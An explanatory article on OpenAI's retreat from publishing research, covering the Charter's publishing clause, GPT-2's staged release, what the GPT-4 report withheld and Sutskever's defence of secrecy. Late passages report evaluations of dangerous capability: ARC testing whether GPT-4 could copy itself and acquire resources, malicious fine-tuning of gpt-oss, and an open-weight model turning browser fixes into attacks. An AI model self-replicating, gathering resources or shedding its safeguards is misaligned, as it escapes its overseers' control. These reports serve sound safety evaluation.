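# OpenAI's retreat from openness: the Charter's publishing clause, the GPT-4 report and "we were wrong"

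## OpenAI's founding promise and the Charter's publishing clause

OpenAI is an American artificial intelligence company best known for the chatbot ChatGPT and the GPT series of large language models, programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded it in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory and promised to share its research. Over the following years it shared less. In 2018 OpenAI adopted a Charter, a short statement of principles, and predicted in it that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing. In March 2023 it released a report on its model GPT-4 that left out nearly all technical detail, and Sutskever, by then chief scientist, said that the earlier openness had been a mistake. People still dispute whether safety or commercial advantage drove the change.

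### What "open" can mean

People on both sides of that dispute use "open" to mean at least five different things, and a developer can often do one without the others.

- Publishing methods means explaining how the developer built a model: its architecture, the training procedure, the amount of computation.
- Releasing weights means letting people download the numbers that a model learned in training. Whoever has them can run the model and modify it, and the developer cannot take them back.
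- Disclosing training data means telling outsiders what material the model learned from, or handing over the collection itself.
- Selling access leaves the model on machines that the developer controls. Customers send requests and receive answers, often through an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software call on the model.
- Reporting safety results means publishing what tests found about a model's dangers and safeguards, nowadays often in a document called a system card.

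The term "open source" adds to the confusion. Strictly, to open-source a system is to release everything others need to use, study and change it, which for an AI model would include data and code. In the debate of 2023, many people used the term for releasing weights alone, or even for publishing methods. A more exact term for a model with downloadable weights is "open-weight", whether or not its data and code are public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) places release options on a scale. At one end are models that outsiders cannot use at all, such as Google's Flamingo. Models available through an API, such as OpenAI's GPT-5, fall in between, and at the other end are models whose weights, data and code anyone may download and use without restriction. The Model Openness Framework divides openness more finely, into 17 components, according to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*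 (2026).

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) notes that developers may withhold the materials needed to replicate a model, such as a technical paper and the training code, because of competition, intellectual property or possible misuse. A company worried about rivals may withhold the same materials as one worried about misuse, so withholding alone is poor evidence of motive.

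### The promises of 2015 to 2017

When OpenAI (2015) introduced itself on 11 December 2015, it said it aimed "to build value for everyone rather than shareholders". Brockman and Sutskever, who signed the announcement, wrote that OpenAI would strongly encourage its researchers to publish, "whether as papers, blog posts, or code", share any patents with the world and "freely collaborate" with other institutions. These promises covered methods and software but did not mention model weights or training data, and they encouraged researchers to publish without requiring it. Brockman and Sutskever also expected from the start to work with companies on research and deployment.

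The certificate of incorporation, which OpenAI's incorporator signed three days before the announcement, is more guarded. It says the corporation "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". "Seek to" promises only effort, and "when applicable" is undefined, which left the people running OpenAI to decide when it applied. The certificate is firmer about money, stating that the corporation "is not organized for the private gain of any person". A copy appears in OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), a filing with California's registry of charities.

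In its 2016 application for tax-exempt status, OpenAI said it intended to make its research "freely available to the public on a nondiscriminatory basis", according to *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*, an Associated Press article carried by ABC News. It said it would regularly put results on its website and share software under open-source licences. It also said it had no plan to develop commercial products, though it intended to keep ownership of its intellectual property. Asked about the application years later, a spokesperson said the organisation's goals had stayed constant while its way of pursuing them had evolved. In January 2016, before OpenAI applied, Sutskever had written in an email, quoted in TheWrap's *After Elon Musk's Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI*, that it would make sense to become less open as AI came closer.

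OpenAI's early tax returns contained a similar promise. American charities must describe their mission or main activities in each annual return, and *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares OpenAI's wording from 2016 to 2024. The 2016 version ended with "we want to openly share our plans and capabilities along the way". *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports the same text in the 2017 return, and OpenAI's California registration form from that year contains a close paraphrase.

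The sentence is missing from the return for 2018, so Willison dates the deletion to that year. But Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc* shows that OpenAI's chief operating officer signed the return on 15 November 2019, well over a year after the Charter appeared. OpenAI did not restore the sentence in any return up to the one for 2024.

### The clause, phrase by phrase

The Charter, which is about a page long, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and gives OpenAI's mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. It then lists principles under four headings: broadly distributed benefits, long-term safety, technical leadership and cooperative orientation. The publishing clause is the last sentence under the last heading. It comes right after OpenAI's commitment to "providing public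 goods that help society navigate the path to AGI".

The clause opens by describing OpenAI's practice in 2018: "Today this includes publishing most of our AI research". The commitment is to provide public goods, and publishing is one example, so OpenAI could stop publishing papers and still argue that it was keeping the commitment by other means. By writing "most", OpenAI also conceded that it was already holding some research back.

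The clause then forecasts, with the words "we expect", that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing". Elsewhere in the Charter, OpenAI uses the verb "commit", most notably when it promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first and to start helping it. A typical trigger for that promise would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The publishing clause has no trigger, and it neither requires nor forbids OpenAI to withhold anything.

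The clause gives only safety and security as reasons for publishing less, and OpenAI defines neither. "Security" could cover misuse by outsiders, theft of the systems or the interests of states. The clause does not mention commercial competition, which OpenAI later cited alongside safety as a reason for disclosing so little in the GPT-4 report. Nor did OpenAI connect the clause to the Charter's passage on "technical leadership", where it wrote that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI to have any effect on AGI's impact. A defender of the company might connect them by arguing that a laboratory that gives away its methods may lose that position, but then almost any trade secret could count as a safety measure.

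"Traditional publishing" is also vague. It most naturally means papers and perhaps code, both mentioned in the 2015 announcement. The Charter does not cover weights, training data or paid access. OpenAI also wrote that it expected to "reduce" such publishing, not to end it.

At the end of the clause, OpenAI also predicts that the same concerns will increase "the importance of sharing safety, policy, and standards research". Read strictly, this is only a prediction about importance, but together with the commitment to public goods in the previous sentence, it amounts to a promise that OpenAI will share more of this work as it publishes less of the rest. Outsiders can check this part of the clause most easily, by comparing what OpenAI discloses about a model's risks with what it discloses about how the model works.

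OpenAI did not specify in the clause whether researchers, executives or the board decide that a piece of research is too dangerous to publish. It set no test for that decision, such as a level of capability or a kind of misuse, and no time limit on withholding. Nor did it commit to reconsidering once a danger has passed or others have published the same thing. OpenAI can fairly cite the clause as early notice that it would publish less, but the clause is weak support for any particular decision to withhold research because it gives readers no standard for judging that decision.

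### GPT-2, the first application

OpenAI first invoked the clause on 14 February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, whose count is a measure of its size). OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from eight million web pages. Given an opening, GPT-2 could continue it coherently for a page or more, though only about half of its attempts on familiar subjects were reasonable.

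*Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2, lists the misuses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, spam and phishing. Because of these risks, OpenAI withheld the weights, dataset and training code, and released a much smaller model and a technical paper. It quoted the publishing clause and described GPT-2 as potentially "the early beginnings of such concerns". This was the first time OpenAI applied its clause about "traditional publishing", and it still published the paper.

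OpenAI knew that other researchers could rebuild the model. It argued that withholding it would initially limit the number of organisations able to do so and would give the field time to discuss the consequences. It called the decision an experiment, admitted that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", and said it would discuss the strategy again in six months.

What followed was a staged release, in which a developer publishes smaller versions of a model first and watches for misuse before publishing larger ones. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's report on the process, gave the steps. (OpenAI had at first put the three smaller sizes at 117, 345 and 762 million.)

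| Month in 2019 | Parameters | What else OpenAI released |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Technical paper; code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes; part of the training text |
| August | 774 million | Model agreement for sharing systems with other organisations; first version of the report |
| November | 1.5 billion | A detector for GPT-2 text; updated report |

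Between releases, OpenAI monitored websites and forums with a history of disinformation and hate campaigns, and gave four research institutions early access to the larger models. Solaiman and colleagues found people discussing misuse but no direct misuse in public forums. Those who discussed it showed little technical understanding, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. With the last release, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

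The partners' results were less comforting. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 (trained it further on a narrower set of texts) and showed that it could then produce propaganda for white supremacists, jihadist Islamists, Marxists or anarchists. A Cornell University team asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of ten. The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI took the small difference between the last two scores as a reason to release the full model, since it added little to the danger from the models already released. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, but the company had written in August that a working system would probably need 99.9% or more.

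It is unclear how much the lack of observed misuse proves. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that state-backed groups, the most likely to have both the means and the motive for misuse, are very hard to observe. For nearly the whole period, the public had only the smaller models, so the monitoring could not show what people would have done with the largest. Replication had also weakened the case for waiting. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had rebuilt GPT-2, and by November other developers had released larger language models.

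Opinion outside OpenAI was mixed. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, applauded the gradual release of GPT-2 but told MIT Technology Review that he questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, defended it to the same magazine as practice, saying that a field that hoped to build AGI would need past examples of how to handle high-stakes research and had to create them if none existed. GPT-2 is a good example because OpenAI stated its fear, set a date for review, published evidence that partly weighed against its decision to release, and let the restriction lapse after nine months, though the Charter requires none of these steps.

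In *Our principles*, Altman (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, recalled the nervousness about releasing GPT-2's weights and wrote, "Obviously in retrospect that was a misplaced worry". He added that the worry had led OpenAI to "iterative deployment", its strategy of releasing successive systems and learning from how people use them. The known record supports him on GPT-2. But the 2019 decision may still have been reasonable, since OpenAI made it under an uncertainty it admitted, and the same worry could be justified for a stronger model. OpenAI wrote in 2019 that misuse would become more likely as machine-written text grew more reliable and coherent.

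### GPT-3 and the standing of the clause

In 2020 OpenAI published a paper on the methods behind GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, but withheld the weights and, as TechTalks reported, sold access through an API. OpenAI gave three reasons for this choice. The first was that commercial income would help pay for its work, a reason that does not appear in the publishing clause of the Charter, released two years earlier. Another, which VentureBeat quoted, was that OpenAI could cut off people who abused an API but could not adjust access to an open-source model. In September OpenAI (2020) licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's products, an arrangement that Microsoft (2020) called exclusive.

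The clause has not changed or gained any detail. Altman's "Our principles", dated 26 April 2026, has five headings: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. None deals with publishing research, and the only reference to open source is about helping to secure open-source software. Altman promised to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", but he did not mention the Charter or explain why the principles no longer covered publishing. In *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, Desmarais (2026) treated the document as an update of the 2018 principles and noted that it also omitted the commitment to stop competing with a rival and assist it.

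OpenAI has not withdrawn the Charter, however. It was still on the company's website on 24 June 2026, with the publishing clause worded exactly as OpenAI had quoted it in the GPT-2 announcement. AGORA, an independent archive, has the same text in its copy, *OpenAI Charter*. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the agreement that cleared the company's restructuring, OpenAI's new for-profit public benefit corporation (PBC) must publish the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". The agreement contains no standard for which research OpenAI should publish.

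## What the GPT-4 report withheld and what it disclosed

OpenAI withheld GPT-3's weights but published its methods. When it released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, it withheld most of the methods too. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains dozens of pages of test results and safety findings, but its section on scope has only two sentences on how OpenAI built the model. The next sentence lists what OpenAI left out: the architecture "(including model size)", hardware, training compute, dataset construction, training method, and anything "similar".

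### What OpenAI disclosed

According to those two sentences, GPT-4 is a Transformer-style model, which means it uses the same neural-network design as nearly all large language models. OpenAI first trained it on public and licensed data to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). It then fine-tuned the model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rank a model's answers and the model is trained further to give the kind they prefer. OpenAI had made its earlier chat models in much the same way, so specialists learned almost nothing new. There is a little more detail elsewhere in the report.

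| What OpenAI withheld | The nearest thing it disclosed |
|---|---|
| Architecture and size | A Transformer-style model that takes text and images and produces text |
| Hardware | Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, supported the training |
| Training compute | The compute of some smaller models, as fractions of GPT-4's |
| Dataset construction | Mostly data from up to September 2021, minus some erotic text, plus part of GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems |
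| Training method | Next-token prediction, then RLHF, with a fuller account of the safety training |

OpenAI was much more open about results. It gave GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, simulated versions of exams written for people. On the American bar exam, GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400, around the 90th percentile, while GPT-3.5 scored 213, around the 10th. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, GPT-4 answered 86.4% of questions correctly and GPT-3.5 70.0%. OpenAI also published poor results, such as GPT-4's rating below the 5th percentile on the competitive programming site Codeforces.

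A high test score means less if the model saw the questions in training. OpenAI checked for this by removing the exam questions that GPT-4 had seen, scoring the exams again and reporting the lower of the two scores. It also found that parts of BIG-bench, a large collection of test tasks, had accidentally ended up in the training data, and it dropped that benchmark. Readers have to take these checks on trust, because repeating them requires the training data, which OpenAI did not release.

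The system card attached to the report covers twelve areas of risk, from invented facts to weapons. More than 50 outside experts tested GPT-4. Those who tried using it to research nuclear, chemical and biological weapons found that it sometimes saved several hours compared with a search engine, though its answers were often wrong or too vague to use.

OpenAI also explained some of its safety training in detail, despite stating that it was giving no further details of the training method. A classifier built from GPT-4 receives a user's prompt, the model's answer and a written rubric. It sorts the answer into a category, such as a refusal in the desired style or a reply with harmful content, and the result provides an extra reward signal in training. OpenAI printed one rubric, shortened in the body of the system card and in full in an appendix. It also reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely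 than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. Sharing these details while withholding others fits the Charter's forecast that OpenAI would reduce its traditional publishing and share more safety work.

The only thing OpenAI open-sourced with the report was Evals, a software framework for writing and running tests on models. Outsiders could use it to measure how GPT-4 behaved, but it didn't show how OpenAI had made the model.

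### What readers lost: the example of training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a model's training. For GPT-3, anyone can work it out with a standard approximation:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is roughly the number of operations per parameter for each training token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more.

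*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, gives both inputs, about 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens:

6 × (175 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ operations

OpenAI's own figure in the paper is 3.14 × 10²³, because it uses the more exact parameter count of 174.6 billion. The calculation ignores the Transformer's attention operation, which typically adds less than 10%. With figures like these for several models, researchers can ask how much of an improvement came from more computation and how much from better methods.

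OpenAI disclosed neither GPT-4's parameter count nor the number of tokens it was trained on. Even a reliable leak of the parameter count might not have been enough, because the calculation also depends on the architecture. In a "mixture-of-experts" model, only some of the parameters are used for each token, and N should include only those. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies this rule to Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active for each token. Training on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Using all 400 billion parameters would give about 4.1 × 10²⁵, which is about thirty times too high.

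Outsiders have therefore had to estimate GPT-4's training compute. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, puts it at 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, about 67 times GPT-3's. Epoch based the estimate on the hardware and the length of the training run, and labels it "low-precision". OpenAI has not confirmed the figure.

The uncertainty about GPT-4's compute also affects estimates for other companies' models. Inflection reported using 40% of GPT-4's compute to train Inflection-2.5. Based on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, that would be 8.4 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold of 10²⁵ that the European Union's AI Act uses to pick out the largest models. A modestly higher estimate for GPT-4 would put Inflection-2.5 above the threshold. Epoch AI lists Inflection-2.5 at 10²⁵ because it assumes that Inflection used at least as much compute as for its previous model.

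### A forecast without a scale

The most technical part of the GPT-4 report concerns a forecast of the model's pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text. Researchers had found that this loss falls along a smooth curve as training compute grows. OpenAI used the following form:

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

L is the loss and C the compute. The exponent b is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows, and a scales that term. The constant c is the "irreducible" loss, which would remain however much compute the developer added. OpenAI took this term from *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan et al., 2020), which interprets it, under certain assumptions, as the entropy of the data, meaning the unpredictability in the text itself. The rest of the loss then approximates how far the model's predictions are from the true pattern.

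OpenAI trained small models by the same methods as GPT-4, each with at most 1/10,000 of its compute. It measured their loss on code from its internal codebase, which was not in the training data, then fitted a curve to the results and extended it to predict GPT-4's loss. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using partial results, and the final loss was very close to the curve. If Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute is right, training the largest of the small models took at most 2.1 × 10²¹ operations, slightly fewer than training the version of GPT-3 with 1.3 billion parameters.

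OpenAI tried the same with a measure that is easier to interpret, how often a model solves the programming problems in HumanEval. Before GPT-4's training had finished, OpenAI predicted its success rate from models with at most 1/1,000 of its compute. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast for the third-easiest group, which OpenAI chose to plot, was very accurate. The other forecasts were nearly as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

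OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, larger models had done worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

OpenAI published the form of the loss curve but no values for a, b or c. A patient reader could estimate b and c by measuring the points on OpenAI's chart. GPT-4's compute is out of reach, however, because the chart shows each model's compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, which OpenAI set to 1. Call that fraction x and GPT-4's compute C₄, so that C = xC₄. The curve then becomes:

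L = (aC₄ᵇ)xᵇ + c

The chart reveals only the product in brackets. Any value of C₄ fits the points equally well if a is adjusted to match. The absolute compute of a single small model would have been enough to reveal C₄. For example, if a model at x = 1/10,000 had taken 10²¹ operations, GPT-4 would have taken 10²⁵. OpenAI gave no such figure. Outsiders also could not rerun the test, because it used private code. They learned that the method had worked, which is useful to a competitor deciding whether to pay for a very large training run, but they did not learn the scale at which it had worked.

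### The reasons OpenAI gave

OpenAI explained the omissions in half a sentence, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". It listed competition first, which the Charter's publishing clause does not mention. The order is weak evidence of how much each reason mattered, but Sutskever ranked them explicitly soon afterwards.

OpenAI cited both safety and competition for the whole list of omissions, so a reader cannot tell whether it withheld the model's size because the number was dangerous or because it was valuable. The Charter's clause covers only the first reason. The redactions in the safety sections are much easier to understand. There, OpenAI removed the name of a dangerous chemical and the instructions that an early version of GPT-4 had given for making it. It gave no comparable explanation for withholding details of the hardware.

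OpenAI came closest to explaining how withholding details might serve safety in the system card's passage on "acceleration risk". It feared that releasing systems like GPT-4 could set off a race in which developers lowered their safety standards. If published methods help rivals catch up, withholding them might slow such a race, and would also protect OpenAI's lead. But OpenAI did not make this argument for its omissions. The only part of the Charter the passage quoted was the commitment to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI.

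OpenAI had also recruited forecasters with good track records to predict how different ways of releasing GPT-4 would affect acceleration. They expected that waiting another six months and publicising the model more quietly would reduce acceleration. OpenAI reported no forecast about the effect of withholding technical details.

### Promises to auditors and advisers

OpenAI softened the omissions with two promises. It said it was "committed to independent auditing of our technologies" and had described some first steps in the system card. It also said it planned to give further technical details to "additional third parties", who would advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of transparency.

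The nearest thing to an audit in the system card is the work of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. ARC connected the model to a program that let it run code and delegate tasks to copies of itself, and found it ineffective at copying itself and acquiring resources on its own. OpenAI had given ARC only early versions, some weaker in relevant ways than the released one, and did not let ARC fine-tune them. OpenAI wrote that no one could judge these abilities reliably until ARC tested the final version with ARC's own fine-tuning, but it released GPT-4 without waiting for those tests. ARC tested the model's abilities and did not check OpenAI's account of the data or the training.

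It is hard to hold OpenAI to its promises of audits and of further details for advisers. It named no auditor, set no date and did not commit to publishing the findings. The further details were only for advisers, so OpenAI could have kept that promise without outsiders noticing. Even if advisers did learn more, public questions remained. In 2025, Epoch AI was still estimating GPT-4's compute from its hardware.

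### The loss figures of November 2026

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which gave the pretraining loss of the company's models going back to GPT-3.5. Jakub Pachocki, who had led the work on GPT-4's pretraining, was by then OpenAI's chief scientist. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how this loss, also called log-perplexity, is calculated. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over all the tokens in a text. GPT-4's loss is about 0.91, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 40% for the correct token.

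GPT-4's loss was already partly public, since OpenAI had plotted it in 2023 at just over one bit per word. (A loss of 0.91 is about 1.3 bits per token, which is roughly consistent, though the test code may have differed.) The comparison with later models was new. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluator METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) counted 13 models, all tested on the same code from OpenAI's codebase. They calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 after that, about seven times as fast.

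The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noticed that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart. He inferred that OpenAI's progress in that period had come almost entirely from training after pretraining, except for GPT-4.5, which was simply larger. Outsiders could not have concluded this from benchmark scores alone. The inference is still tentative, because OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can shift the loss per token, and Mowshowitz was unsure whether the chart of losses corrected for this. OpenAI also conceded that the test data was limited.

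Pachocki wrote that publishing the figures "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this. In 2023 OpenAI had cited both competition and safety as reasons to withhold information. Now it treated safety as a reason to publish despite the competitive drawback. The two positions can be consistent, because rivals can learn from a loss figure how good a model is but not how to build it. Together, though, they mean that OpenAI cannot justify secrecy by appealing to safety alone, and has to say which risk a particular disclosure would raise or lower.

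The intended benefit here was coordination. Pachocki proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on loss, and cross each one only once they could better understand and monitor their models. OpenAI's rival Anthropic responded within two weeks. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) includes Anthropic's own loss curve, which Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said is a kind of data laboratories rarely share. He also saw drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss does not cover reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn, among other things, to write code and solve science problems.

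Raschka, who writes textbooks on language models, called the disclosure "great and rare transparency" but wanted to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. OpenAI had drawn such a chart in 2023, with GPT-4's compute set to 1, but in 2026 it plotted the losses against dates. It still had not disclosed GPT-4's parameter count, number of training tokens or training compute, all of which it had published for GPT-3.

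## Sutskever's "we were wrong" and the argument behind it

On 15 March 2023, the day after GPT-4's release, The Verge published James Vincent's interview with Sutskever, *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*. When Vincent asked why OpenAI had changed its approach to sharing its research, Sutskever replied, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." He argued that if you believe, as OpenAI did, that AGI will one day be "extremely, unbelievably potent", then it makes no sense to open-source it. He expected that within a few years it would be "completely obvious to everyone" that open-sourcing AI was unwise.

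In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI cited competition and safety as reasons for secrecy without saying which mattered more. Sutskever said competition mattered more for now, because GPT-4 had taken almost all of OpenAI a very long time to build and many companies wanted to do the same. Safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". He expected that to change as models grew more capable, because at some point anyone who wanted to could quite easily do a great deal of harm with them.

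Sutskever also answered about open-sourcing, when Vincent had asked about sharing research. OpenAI had already withheld GPT-3's weights, and with GPT-4 it began withholding its methods too. A reason that justifies keeping a powerful model's weights off the internet may not justify hiding the model's size.

In a Stanford University talk, excerpted in Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023), Sutskever said the case for openness is that it prevents power from concentrating in the hands of those who build AI. He thought open-sourcing models of low capability was "a great thing". Beyond some level of capability it would become "obviously irresponsible", though people could debate where that level was. His example was an AI that could set up a biological research laboratory on request, doing the paperwork, renting the space, hiring the technicians and collecting the results.

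The interviewer, Ravi Belani, then asked whether this reasoning had led OpenAI to close its models, or whether the company had needed money from Microsoft and others. In the full recording, Stanford eCorner's *Inside OpenAI* (2023), Sutskever replied that capability was "still not that high", so safety was not yet the reason for closing them, and that the field was in a "competitive phase".

These remarks narrow the meaning of "we were wrong". If open-sourcing weak models is a great thing, OpenAI was not wrong to publish its early work. At most, it was wrong to promise openness in 2015 without saying that the openness would end. Sutskever foresaw that end in an email of January 2016, and OpenAI announced it in the Charter two years later.

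### The argument in steps

Sutskever gave a condition and a conclusion. To get from one to the other takes at least four premises:

1. Models will become so capable that a person who wanted to could easily use them to do great harm.
2. Disclosing a model gives that capability to people who would misuse it.
3. Withholding the model keeps the capability from them, or delays them for long enough to matter.
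4. The harm avoided is greater than what the world loses when outsiders cannot study the model.

In 2023, the claim that models would become dangerous was a prediction. OpenAI's testers had found GPT-4 only modestly useful for research on weapons and ineffective at copying itself. There is stronger evidence now. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 report in which GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. Anyone can download a model with this capability for harm, though it falls far short of the catastrophe Sutskever had in mind, and defenders can use the same models to find flaws first.

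Whether disclosure passes on a model's danger depends on what the developer discloses. Anyone who downloads the weights has the model's capabilities immediately and can train away its safeguards. A description of methods, including details such as the parameter count, is useful only to someone who can also pay for a very large training run, so it doesn't help a lone terrorist.

Methods could still reach such a person indirectly, if a rival used them to build a similar model and then released or lost control of its weights. Vincent noted that Meta's language model LLaMA had leaked online only weeks before GPT-4's release. This is the best safety argument for keeping methods secret, but it is hard to separate from the commercial argument, because in both cases the harm begins when a rival catches up.

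OpenAI was selling access to GPT-4, so the fair comparison is between releasing a model and selling monitored access to it. Selling access also gives the capability to some people who will misuse it, but the developer can watch for abuse and close accounts.

Withholding has given proprietary developers a lead of months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the time between each major open-weight model's release and the date a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score on an index of benchmark results.

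| Open-weight model | Release of weights | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo (Amazon) | December 2026 | 175 |

On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, but its gap had grown to 93 days. It scored 337 on the index, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached about three months earlier. The leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

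Other measures give different gaps. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had lagged by four months on average since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and puts the gap at four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions outsiders cannot see, possibly because developers tune their models to the public tests. The research firm SemiAnalysis judged that open models caught up with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo only in July 2024, with Llama 3.1 405B. Raschka placed the same model just 71 days behind the frontier. All these comparisons cover only released models. As Raschka pointed out, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, so their true lead could be longer.

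The effect of withholding weights is clearer than the effect of withholding methods. If the leading laboratories had released their weights, there would have been no gap. Nobody knows how much sooner rivals would have matched GPT-4 if OpenAI had described how it built the model, because money, chips and skilled staff also held them back.

Whether a few months are enough depends on the danger. A software company can fix a flaw and send out the update in that time, but developing and stockpiling a vaccine usually takes much longer. A delay also helps only if somebody uses it to prepare, and Sutskever's argument doesn't guarantee that anybody will.

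### What outsiders lose

Most critics in 2023 were in effect attacking the fourth premise. Ben Schmidt, vice-president of information design at Nomic AI, told Vincent that people cannot make informed decisions about where a model will fail unless they know what assumptions went into it. He compared GPT-4 to a self-driving car that had never trained in snow.

Testers find only the failures they think to look for, and knowing what is in the training data helps them decide where to look. Letting users test the model directly, even with the Evals software OpenAI had released, therefore doesn't fully answer Schmidt's objection. Nor would OpenAI have had to open-source the model to address it. A list of the languages, periods and kinds of text in the training data would have met a good part of the objection. Sutskever's argument barely addresses it, because such a list seems unlikely to help a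 terrorist.

William Falcon, chief executive of Lightning AI, accepted that OpenAI had every right as a company to keep its methods secret, but thought doing so set a "bad precedent". In remarks to VentureBeat that Vincent quoted, he said GPT-4 would go wrong and asked how ethical researchers were then supposed to suggest solutions.

OpenAI has a better reply here, which is that when a model runs only on the developer's machines, outsiders can report a fault and the developer can correct it for every user at once. Each downloaded copy of a model keeps the fault until its owner replaces it. Still, some remedies involve retraining a model or examining its internal workings, and outsiders without the weights can only ask the developer to try those.

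Sutskever granted that there was "merit" in the idea that open-sourcing models helps people develop safeguards. If more people studied the models, he said, "we would learn more about them, and that would be good". He replied that OpenAI already gave certain academic and research institutions access. Such access provides some of the benefit at little risk, but OpenAI chooses the researchers and sets the terms. For example, it had not let the Alignment Research Center fine-tune GPT-4.

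Jess Whittlestone, head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Vincent that OpenAI had good reasons for withholding details, but that there were also valid concerns about the centralisation of power. She said that individual companies should not be making these decisions. She wanted agreed practices, with independent third parties helping to examine a model's risks and judge whether to release it.

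OpenAI could have replied that no such body was ready to judge GPT-4 in March 2023 and that somebody had to decide. That is a fair defence of a single decision, but not of a permanent arrangement. Whittlestone's worry also exposes a weakness in Sutskever's argument. He used AGI's potency only as a reason against openness, but the more potent a technology is, the more it matters who controls it, as he acknowledged at Stanford. Potency is therefore a reason both for and against openness, and settling the question requires comparing the danger from many possible misusers with the danger from a few unchecked owners.

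### Where the conclusion begins to hold

Sutskever did not say how capable a model must be before open-sourcing it becomes irresponsible. OpenAI had to choose a threshold in August 2025, when it released the weights of its gpt-oss models. It used the "High" level of its Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking dangerous capabilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI reported in the model card that the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, did not reach High in any of them as released.

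OpenAI also imitated an attacker who trains the model further, a method that Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) called malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks*. For biology, they trained gpt-oss on tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, which are exercises in breaking into a computer system to find hidden text. Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below High in both areas.

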